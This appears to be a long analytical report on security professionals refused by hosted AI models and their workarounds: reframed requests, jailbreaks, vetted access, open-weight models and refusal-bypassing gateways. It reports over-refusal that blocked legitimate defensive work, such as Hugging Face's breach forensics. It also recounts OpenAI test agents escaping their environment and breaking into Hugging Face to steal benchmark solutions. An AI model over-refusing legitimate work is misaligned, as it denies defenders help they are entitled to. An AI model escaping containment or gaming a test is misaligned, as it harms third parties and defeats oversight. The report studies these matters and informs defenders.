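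Professionals who are refused after honestly stating their purpose may be tempted to invent a different one. CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026), an article for security managers, describes models refusing penetration testers who want code to demonstrate a flaw and red-teamers who want realistic phishing emails for staff training. It says that models refuse direct requests for offensive techniques, while "indirect or educational framing often yields partial guidance." The article cites no data or named practitioner for this claim, so it is evidence that some people believe reframing works, but not of how often it does.

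The test by Saebo's team partly supports the claim. An educational framing got GPT-5.6 Terra to attempt many more risky tasks, but the same words made Opus 5.5 refuse safe ones. A tester who learned the framing on Terra could therefore have safe tasks refused when using it on Opus 5.5.

Saebo and colleagues call their four statements realistic user context in one part of the paper and jailbreaks in another. Both labels fit, because the coursework statement is honest context when a student types it and an invented framing when a consultant does. The provider can't tell from the text which it is, just as it can't tell the comedians who really were writing fiction from people who pretend to be.

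An invented framing can also make the answer less useful to the professional. If a consultant poses as a student, the model may pitch its answer at a classroom exercise and leave out details that matter on a client's live system. The guidance that CSO Online describes may therefore be partial both because the model is withholding information and because it is answering a question about an invented situation.

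Some security professionals write jailbreak prompts as part of their job. CSO Online reports that HiddenLayer researchers got past a set of OpenAI guardrails in October 2025, and that Cisco researchers attacked open-weight models over several turns of conversation and succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Both groups were trying to break the safeguards in order to test them.

A malware analyst who pastes in a jailbreak prompt to finish an ordinary report is doing something different. Campbell writes that defenders "quietly work around the tools", but his data include no case of an analyst doing this. It is unknown how many professionals use jailbreak prompts this way.

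### Why copied claims stop working

A claim of authority is useful to a provider only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows exactly how useful:

odds of legitimacy after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of professionals who make it ÷ share of attackers who make it)

Suppose four professionals send a certain kind of request for every attacker who does, so the odds that a request is legitimate are 4 to 1. If 60% of the professionals and 20% of the attackers state a credential, professionals are three times as likely to state one, so a stated credential triples the odds to 12 to 1. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

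| Situation | Professionals who state a credential | Attackers who state one | Odds after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers copy the claim | 60% | 20% | 12 to 1 |
| Attackers copy it as often as professionals make it | 60% | 60% | 4 to 1 |
| Attackers copy it more often | 60% | 90% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Professionals give up on it and invent other stories | 20% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

If 60% of attackers state a credential too, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the provider learns nothing from the claim. If attackers make the claim more often than professionals do, a professional who honestly states a credential looks more likely to be an attacker. A model that had learned this pattern would behave much as Campbell and colleagues think theirs did.

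The last row matters most for workarounds. The attackers in it haven't changed, and the credential loses its value because professionals have stopped using it. Each of them may have a good reason to pose as a student, but together they make the credential weaker evidence for colleagues who still state it truthfully. They also make real students less believable when they say they are students.

Now suppose that the provider answers a request only when the odds that it is legitimate are at least 10 to 1. At first, professionals who state a credential get an answer. The provider refuses those who don't, because attackers are twice as likely as professionals to state none (80% against 40%), which halves the odds to 2 to 1. This gives attackers a reason to claim a credential too. Once they do so as often as professionals, the odds for people who state one fall to 4 to 1, and the provider refuses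 everyone.

Honest professionals who used to get answers now have to find another way to get them. Some will find a story that still works, but attackers will find it too and it will stop working, so refusals and workarounds both increase with each round.

Economists call messages that take no effort or expense to send "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 model, summarised in *The Confidence Game* (2026), showed that such messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry none. A sentence in a prompt is close to a pure example of cheap talk. Providers can address the problem by vetting users for access, which makes a false claim harder to sustain, or by giving less weight to claims and more to what the answer would enable, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

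Real models learn from training examples rather than by applying Bayes' rule to their actual users, and those examples may poorly represent the people who send requests. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless wording that appears in harmful training examples can become a cue for refusal. If many of those examples included a false credential, a model could learn to treat credentials as a cue for refusal even if nearly everyone who states one is honest. The loop would then start with the training data, before any real attacker had copied anything.

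No one appears to have measured the whole loop. Each experiment on stated context captures one moment, and the experiments use different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether a claim loses its value over time. A proper test would follow the same claim through successive versions of a model, and researchers would need to know which users were telling the truth. Providers that run vetted-access schemes may be able to come close, because they know which applicants proved their credentials and may still have the requests those people sent before approval.

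## Security researchers refused by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers passed flagged security requests to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, so researchers outside that group knew the classifiers were blocking their access to those abilities.

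### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic built the cybersecurity classifiers to catch offensive work in general, including scouting a target, writing exploits and moving between machines on a network. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal, which is probably true for easy questions. Users lost more on hard ones because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

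The safeguards also made jailbreak prompts a less promising workaround. The classifiers screened for jailbreak attempts as well as dangerous subjects, so a professional who used a jailbreak prompt could trigger a block that an honest request would have avoided. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for attack plans, exploits and ways to evade detection, some worded plainly and others using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In a bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

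Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. It is an upper limit on disruption across all users, but not a false-positive rate, which would be the share of harmless sessions that the classifiers flagged.

A low average can hide heavy disruption in a few fields, as with OpenAI's traffic figures, and outside tests suggest that it did here. The testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis ran a broader set of tasks, and about 8% fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Benchmark questions are probably harder than everyday requests,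 so working analysts may have been refused less often than Vals AI was.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the caution in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the public was never going to get an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to being switched to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This argument is persuasive for a programmer who occasionally triggers a classifier. But a security analyst whose requests nearly all fall back to Opus gets little from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer, though the analyst is no worse off than before the launch.

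### Three days in June

Security professionals started complaining about Fable 5 within the three days it was available before Anthropic had to withdraw it. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of SANS, told CSO Online that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. In July, Anthropic published four bands of security requests. It put incident response, log analysis and threat hunting in the benign band and said that any blocks there were likely to be false positives, so the rerouting Lee described was probably over-refusal.

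Refusals to look for vulnerabilities are harder to judge. Protos' early report *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* concerned the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, where an auditor and a thief might ask for the same search. Anthropic later explained that it wanted to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models could already find, and to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. A classifier can hardly apply that rule from the request alone, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it. Anthropic also said that it still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests, which include ordinary vulnerability searches.

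OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* includes a post by an anonymous Reddit user who complained that every question went to Opus 4.8, even though the work was software security research that didn't involve attacking anyone. The user suspected Anthropic of trying to push researchers onto paid plans.

These complaints show what triggered the safeguards, but they are weaker evidence about model switching because Fable 5 soon became unavailable for an unrelated reason. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anyone who changed models in those weeks may have done so only because Fable 5 was unavailable.

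The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers who got past the safeguards. Using their method, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code.

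Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its tests were right, the classifier it trained in response blocked help that a researcher could get from several weaker models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that the episode had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

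### Researchers who left and researchers who stayed

In July, TechCrunch interviewed people who work in offensive security, finding and exploiting flaws as an attacker would. The Italian site Blasting News published what appears to be a summary of those interviews. It covers four researchers and describes only one as preferring open models.

Paolo Stagno works at Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. He prefers running open models locally to using cloud models, whose restrictions would compromise offensive research. Blasting News doesn't describe a particular refusal that made him leave cloud models, so he may have avoided them from the start. He also has another reason to avoid them, since an undisclosed vulnerability loses much of its value if it leaks.

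Refusals hardly affect Giuseppe Cali. He uses AI only for the early stages of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. He doesn't use it to automate the search for bugs or to write advanced exploits. Anthropic classes reverse engineering of malware as benign, so his experience is consistent with the company's stated policy. Researchers in the same field can therefore get very different numbers of refusals, depending on which tasks they give to AI.

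Chris Thompson, chief executive of the security company RemoteThreat, complained that guardrails are inconsistent and can change from one day to the next. Testers can plan around a model that always refuses exploit work, but if a model that helped on Monday refuses on Tuesday, they may find out halfway through a client's assessment.

The remaining researcher, who stayed anonymous, said the models were almost unusable for offensive research without vetted access. Blasting News does not report that either this researcher or Thompson switched to another model. They may have stayed because hosted models still help with the rest of their work, or they may have switched without mentioning it.

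### Andrew Ng's security review

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng (2026) describes how his team switched AI models to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that does office tasks such as preparing documents and sending messages. The team first tried two hosted coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

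Codex mapped the ways someone might attack the software reasonably well, but then refused to go further. Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request for a security scan, and Claude Code would have continued with a less capable model. The team instead completed the review with two open-weight Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, running them through OpenWorker itself.

The team's reason for switching is unusually clear, because it moved the same task to open models only after two hosted systems had refused it. Ng is less clear about what the team gained. He says the open models let the team make progress and gain confidence in the software's security, but not which flaws they found or how serious those were. He doesn't report trying the weaker Claude model, so the review might have gone just as well if the team had accepted the downgrade. He also doesn't say whether the open models ran on the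 team's own computers, which would determine whether any outside company could see the work.

Ng had an interest in telling this story. He promotes open-weight models, and in the same letter he urges readers to keep up the political fight for them. Using OpenWorker for the review also advertised his own product, announced the week before. His interest doesn't cast much doubt on the refusals, since he published an image of Fable 5's warning. But his team had just built an agent designed to work with any model, so they could switch models far more easily than most security departments could.

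Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help a team find problems in its own code. But a model can't verify who owns the code it is given. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker looking for a way into its users' computers could submit the same files with the same request. A refusal would hinder that attacker only if other capable models refused too, and Ng's team found two that didn't refuse.

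### What later releases allowed

Anthropic has since relaxed its rules for the kind of request that Ng's team made. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, any user of the model may search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 users already could. The change helps people who have the code, such as open-source maintainers. It does less for a penetration tester who attacks a running system from outside, because Anthropic designed the safeguards to block the same risky dual-use work as before.

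Anthropic also reports that the Fable 5.1 safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The 5.1 safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Its summary gives no rate for any of the three models, so outsiders can't tell how much false positives have fallen.

Some people frustrated by Fable 5 could move to another Claude model, where they would still be subject to Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index of general work, against 60 for Fable 5 with fallback, and cost less per task. But the index doesn't measure hacking ability. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so a researcher who needs the strongest security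 model would still notice the difference.

Users also lost less capability when they triggered a fallback, at least in biology. In a later post on biology safeguards, Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch.

Anthropic offers its Enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review. Customers get the findings without direct access to Mythos. A product like this could have handled much of what Ng's team wanted, though not the exploit development that a penetration tester needs.

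Tests by Saebo's team showed that most users of the newer hosted models still could not get help with exploit work. Professionals who need this help from a leading model have to persuade the provider to trust them.

### Vetted access as an alternative to leaving

Vetted access relies on checks made outside the conversation. These checks matter more if the model is easily persuaded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

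In July 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was free and had one level of access. Approval unlocked high-risk dual-use work, but not prohibited uses. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so approval would not have unblocked Fable 5 for Ng's team. Anthropic expected that it would sometimes wrongly decline eligible applicants and might still block approved users' legitimate work.

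Some people could not apply because of how they accessed the model. The programme was unavailable on Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer Claude. A developer of security apps wrote in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Opus 4.8 had become basically unusable in Cursor. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but the developer could not find a way to. A reply said that Cursor was working on it and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

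Access also depended on nationality and location. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, but by then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

Anthropic reorganised the programme in October and added Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October, describes three tiers.

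| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development and offensive tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand |
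| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Defense Access covers some work, such as incident response, that Anthropic had already called benign. It offers verified users fewer interruptions in this work, which suggests that false positives were still common enough to matter.

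The requirements rise steeply with the tier. Individuals who want Defense Access need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must attest to security measures that include background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. A penetration-testing firm must also prove its standing, for example with a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

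- business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
- a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

These rules leave out some legitimate professionals. An independent researcher who writes exploits can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. A new firm with one certified tester would need one of the stronger proofs to qualify. Anthropic has a reason to be strict, since a criminal could register a company and put up a website in a few days. But the rules also make open-weight models more attractive to anyone who can't meet them.

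Approval doesn't automatically cover work for clients, which is most of what a penetration-testing firm does. The firm has to apply again for each service it offers. Its own staff must operate the model and review its output, and the client may receive only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which would exclude many types of security apps.

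Data retention can be an obstacle for people who handle a client's secrets. Anthropic requires it for almost everyone in the programme so that it can monitor for misuse, although organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos may keep their exemption for internal work. At launch, Anthropic also required 30-day retention for all Fable 5 traffic. A tester whose contract forbids retention might choose a local model without ever being refused.

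OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives selected and verified users models with fewer restrictions, according to Blasting News. Like Anthropic's programme, it gives professionals a reason to stay with a provider that can monitor their work, but only if they can pass the checks in time.

Security teams can apply for access before they need it. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse them and to use the results to plan how they would keep operating. A two-day wait for a decision is short for a planned code review, but a team that discovers during a break-in that its model won't read the attacker's commands will probably need to use another model or analyse them by hand in the meantime.

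## Hugging Face's breach investigation in July 2026

Andrew Ng's team had time to find a replacement when two hosted systems refused it during a review of its own product. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into refusals while it was dealing with a break-in. The main account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. A longer technical timeline followed on 27 July.

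The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with reduced refusals and without the usual classifiers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the agents escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its servers to get them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test a week later.

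### What the team needed from a model

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The team then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The final count was 17,613 over five days, with 7,677 on 11 July alone. Most of the actions failed, so the few that succeeded were hard to find. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, reproduces passages in which the company says that reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical.

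The team first sent the material to leading models through their providers' commercial interfaces. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads (code that an attacker runs on a victim's machine) and traces of the channels the agents used to control their tools. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

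With GLM 5.2, the team rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It also had to decode the agents' messages. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the agents had split their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, such as passwords and access tokens. Decoding the data with the key revealed four times as many. The refused work mattered because a company can't be sure it has cancelled every stolen password until it knows which ones the thief has.

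Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the payloads this way, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The extract doesn't compare GLM 5.2 with another model on the same logs, so the case shows that an open model was good enough for this job, but not that it did as well as the hosted models would have.

### Why a log of an attack looks like an attack

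A safeguard classifier assesses text, and the text of an attack is the same whoever submits it. When an intruder runs a command that copies a machine's passwords, the log records the command verbatim, so a responder who uploads the log gives the classifier the same text the intruder typed. The upload is innocent because the intruder ran the command and the responder is investigating it, but neither the log nor a claim typed alongside it can establish those facts.

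The more material an analyst submits, the more likely a block becomes. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If a classifier flagged a random 1% of clusters, a batch of 100 would get through without a flag only about 37% of the time, and the full set would trigger about 63 flags. The 1% figure is invented and probably far too low for real attack commands. An analyst who submits a whole intrusion will almost certainly notice the classifier, even though someone asking about one suspicious command might never do so.

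A responder's questions also resemble an attacker's, since someone who had obtained a payload and wanted to reuse it would also ask what it does and how it works. Decoding scrambled text adds another problem, because a successful answer contains readable attack code. A filter on the model's answers could block that code even if the filter on requests had let the scrambled version through.

Anthropic had set its classifiers to be especially cautious just before the break-in. The company said on 30 June, as quoted by The Stack, that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier." A file full of live exploits could hardly meet that standard, even though Anthropic's July policy classed log analysis and incident response as benign.

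Making classifiers less sensitive would also make them miss more attacks. In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe. A system that can detect an attack in progress will also tend to flag the victim's records of that attack, unless it can reliably distinguish the two.

Rewording offers little help here because the alarming words in an attack log are the evidence. A penetration tester can describe a job in milder terms, but removing those words from a log would leave the model with nothing useful to analyse. The student defenders in Campbell's study got no refusals for log analysis, but the study doesn't report what their logs contained.

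Repeated attempts also risk getting an account flagged. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders in a live incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads or that get their account flagged. He didn't say that any provider had flagged Hugging Face's account. But a team that fears losing access to a model it uses for other work has good reason to switch to another model after a few refusals.

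### Which models refused

Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused its requests in its 16 July account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 27 July it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work." *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (DeepLearning.AI) gives the same names. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

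The phrase "a large part" is milder than the first account, in which Hugging Face wrote that using the hosted models "did not work." The models evidently did some of the analysis. Hugging Face may have found help with only the harmless parts of a log useless, because its investigators would still have had to handle the dangerous parts. It may also have preferred to use one system for the whole job.

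Both models came from Anthropic, although Hugging Face had referred to "providers" in the plural on 16 July, so the published accounts don't establish that OpenAI's or Google's models would have refused the same logs. Trying a second Claude model was also a weak test of the alternatives, because flagged Fable requests already fell back to Opus 4.8.

Hugging Face is the only source for the refusals. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun its forensic work with open models before the two security teams connected, but OpenAI couldn't see what Claude had refused. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI into how the agents behaved, so it doesn't settle whether the refusals happened either. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue has spoken against policies that would restrict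 them. Still, the refusals fit Anthropic's description of its classifiers, and Hugging Face named the models in a public report that Anthropic could have disputed.

Hugging Face also contrasted its own position with that of the attacker, who was not bound by any usage policy. At the time, it wrongly supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI had reduced the refusals itself for the test, and an internal research model did most of the damage. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* reports METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the malicious activity. The case is good evidence of what happens when a defender is refused, but weak evidence of how criminals get their models.

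### How long the refusals delayed the work

Cisco Talos says that switching to GLM 5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, while Hugging Face says that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Both can be true because Talos is comparing the response with one in which a hosted model answered at the first attempt, and Hugging Face is comparing AI-assisted analysis with conventional work. Neither says how much time passed between the first refusal and the first useful answer from GLM 5.2, and Talos cites no source for the delay.

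Judging by the dates, the refusals can't have delayed the investigation by more than three or four days. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and the agents' last recorded action was on Monday 13 July. By Thursday the team had tried the hosted models, set up GLM 5.2, analysed more than 17,000 events and published its findings. The delay was probably much shorter, since the rest of the work had to fit into the same period.

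The refusals probably didn't give the agents more time inside the network. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base while it was working to stop them, and the big analysis could hardly have started before then. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) also places GLM 5.2's work in the review after containment. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead credits GLM 5.2 with containing the rogue agent, which is more than Hugging Face claimed for the model.

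Slow escalation of alerts looks like a more serious problem. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. noze reports that several security tools detected signs of them, but nobody gave the alerts the right urgency or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

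Delay after containment can still do harm. An intruder who has been locked out may still have passwords that work until somebody cancels them, and these agents had also obtained a signing key that let them create valid access tokens. The intruder in this case turned out to be a test system whose owner wanted to help, but a criminal gang could have used or sold the same credentials while the investigators looked for a model.

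### Confidentiality and hardware

Running GLM 5.2 locally also kept attacker data and credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which the company called a second benefit. Confidentiality alone can't explain the switch, however, because the team had first sent the logs to hosted models.

Hugging Face's assurance about data must apply only to the work it did with GLM 5.2. A provider must receive a request before blocking it, so Hugging Face had already sent out some attack data. It doesn't say whether it removed the credentials from those first requests. Removing them all would have been difficult because one purpose of the analysis was to find the exposed credentials.

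The switch required hardware that many organisations don't have. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and storing them at the common precision of 16 bits each would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take about 370 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary workstation has, and the logs need additional memory.

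One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be useful, or whether defenders without a large AI server were helpless. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop AI computers could run GLM 5.2 well enough for forensic work and would not cost a fortune. Four such machines together have about 512 gigabytes of memory, which is probably enough, but the reader offered no test of how quickly they would process a log of this size.

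The skills needed to run an open-weight model may be scarcer than the hardware. Talos points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, so its staff could run one at short notice. A hospital or city council in the same position might have spent the first day of an incident learning how to install one. If an AI system refused to help such an organisation, its staff might analyse the incident manually or not at all, and the public would be less likely to hear about it.

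### Vetted access after the event

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access scheme and was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. This came eight days after the agents' last action, too late to prevent the original refusals. Hugging Face's case was also unusual because OpenAI's own models had attacked it, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary victim would pass the checks.

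OpenAI's scheme also can't change what Anthropic's models refuse. PromptArmor, a security company, adds that access with reduced guardrails often covers only some of a provider's models, so it is unclear whether such schemes would have solved Hugging Face's problem. An organisation that relies on vetted access needs its provider's approval for the specific model it will use.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they could run on their own infrastructure, and to have it ready before an incident, so that they could avoid being locked out by guardrails and keep sensitive data in-house. noze suggests that an organisation's incident plan should name the model staff will use when the usual one refuses, and that staff should test it in advance.

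Teams can follow this advice and still use hosted models. Hugging Face presents a local model as emergency equipment, which a team might keep for years and seldom use. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. Some commentators drew broader conclusions, including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who cited the incident to argue against limits on American models.

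### What Talos's options cost

Talos goes further, arguing that security teams should decide for themselves what their AI will do, so that a provider's policy change can't stop their work. It proposes four ways to do this but doesn't estimate what any of them would cost.

| Option | What the organisation gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on its own hardware or a dedicated private cloud | Full control over the model and its safeguards | Large upfront spending, specialist staff and possibly months of waiting for chips |
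| Run a model of its choice on a hosting company's computers | No added refusals and no hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared capacity may bring back guardrails and data-sharing |
| Use a gateway that sends refused requests to an unrestricted model | Leading hosted models for most work, and an answer when they refuse | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret the same request differently |
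| Share a model with other organisations in its industry | Pooled costs and rules set by the members | Members must agree on the rules, and all may need the model at once during a widespread attack |

The first option comes closest to what Hugging Face did. The second avoids refusals but gives up some of the confidentiality that Hugging Face valued, because the logs go to another company. Talos calls the shared model the most speculative of the four. It would build on the industry groups that already exchange threat information, but those groups would have to decide who may ask an unrestricted model for an exploit, which is harder than deciding who may read a warning.

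All four options also depend on the replacement being good enough. Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that once justified putting up with guardrails. GLM 5.2's work for Hugging Face partly supports this, but a later test suggests that a large gap remains, at least for offensive work. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a researcher gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to attack an isolated test server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight GLM 5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. This was one task at one firm, and adapting an exploit is harder than explaining one in a log. Even so, a penetration tester who takes refused work to an open model may get an answer that doesn't work.

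### How a gateway makes displacement routine

A gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's staff and its models. It forwards each request to the hosted model and, if that model refuses, sends the same request to a smaller model that the organisation controls and that will not refuse it. The user gets an answer either way and may not notice which model gave it.

Talos's design closely resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that Anthropic's weaker model stays under Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring. Talos's fallback model has only the safeguards that the organisation chooses to add, and the provider never sees its answer.

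People at Hugging Face noticed the refusals, knew that the task was legitimate and set up another model. With a gateway, somebody decides to switch models once, when configuring it, and the gateway applies that decision to every later refusal. If staff sent 1,000 requests a day and the hosted model refused them at the 12.2% rate that Campbell's team found among student defenders, the gateway would redirect about 122 a day. Current models may refuse more or fewer, but at a similar rate displacement would be routine. Automated agents would increase the numbers because they can send requests all night with nobody watching.

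The gateway can't distinguish over-refusals from justified refusals. It would forward both a malware analyst's blocked log and a request from an employee who wanted to break into a colleague's account. Talos says that organisations should keep safeguards under their own control. But a team that installs a gateway to avoid one set of filters then has to build and maintain another, and Talos doesn't list that work among the gateway's drawbacks.

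Refusals are hard to recognise. A gateway that relied on a phrase detector like the one in Campbell's study, which raised many false alarms, would unnecessarily send questions the first model had already answered to a weaker one. It would also tend to miss partial compliance, so the user would get an incomplete answer presented as a complete one.

A gateway also does not protect confidential material, because every request goes to the hosted provider first, including any stolen credentials in it. Only refused requests then go to the local model. A team that shares Hugging Face's second reason for using GLM 5.2 would have to send sensitive logs straight to its own model.

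Automatic switching also removes much of the pressure to fix false positives. An analyst may complain to the provider or apply for vetted access after losing an hour to one, but has little reason to do either when another model answers within seconds. The provider then sees only a blocked request with no follow-up. A gateway could easily keep the count of refusals that Talos recommends, but the provider would benefit only if somebody sent it the figures.

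Talos proposes such a gateway but names no organisation that runs one, so the proposal is not evidence of how defenders now behave. An organisation could have its gateway hold certain requests until a person approves them. This would restore some of the judgement that Hugging Face's staff exercised, but also some of the delay that the gateway is meant to remove.

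## Uncensored and specialised models for professional work

A team that installs a gateway needs a second model that will answer when the first refuses. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team turned to general-purpose open-weight models from Chinese companies. Professionals can also switch to uncensored or specialised models. Researchers have counted the uncensored models and tested some, but know very little about who uses them.

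### How many uncensored models there are

Hugging Face hosts most uncensored models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and descriptions of the site's repositories (the pages from which people download a model's files) for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". After removing models that don't generate text, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025. They made up less than 0.5% of the more than 2 million models Hugging Face hosted at the time.

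A keyword search could match models whose refusals nobody had changed, such as one labelled "roleplay" because it was built for interactive fiction. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a similar search in which a language model then checked whether each result really involved removing safeguards, and rejected 30.3% of them. Sokhansanj used different keywords, so the same percentage may not apply, but the 8,608 models probably include some with their refusals intact.

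NPR published a narrower count in May 2026, in a story that its member station Michigan Public posted online as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The count covers only "abliterated" models, whose publishers have edited the parameters to suppress refusals.

| Source | Period | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that matched the keywords | 8,608 |
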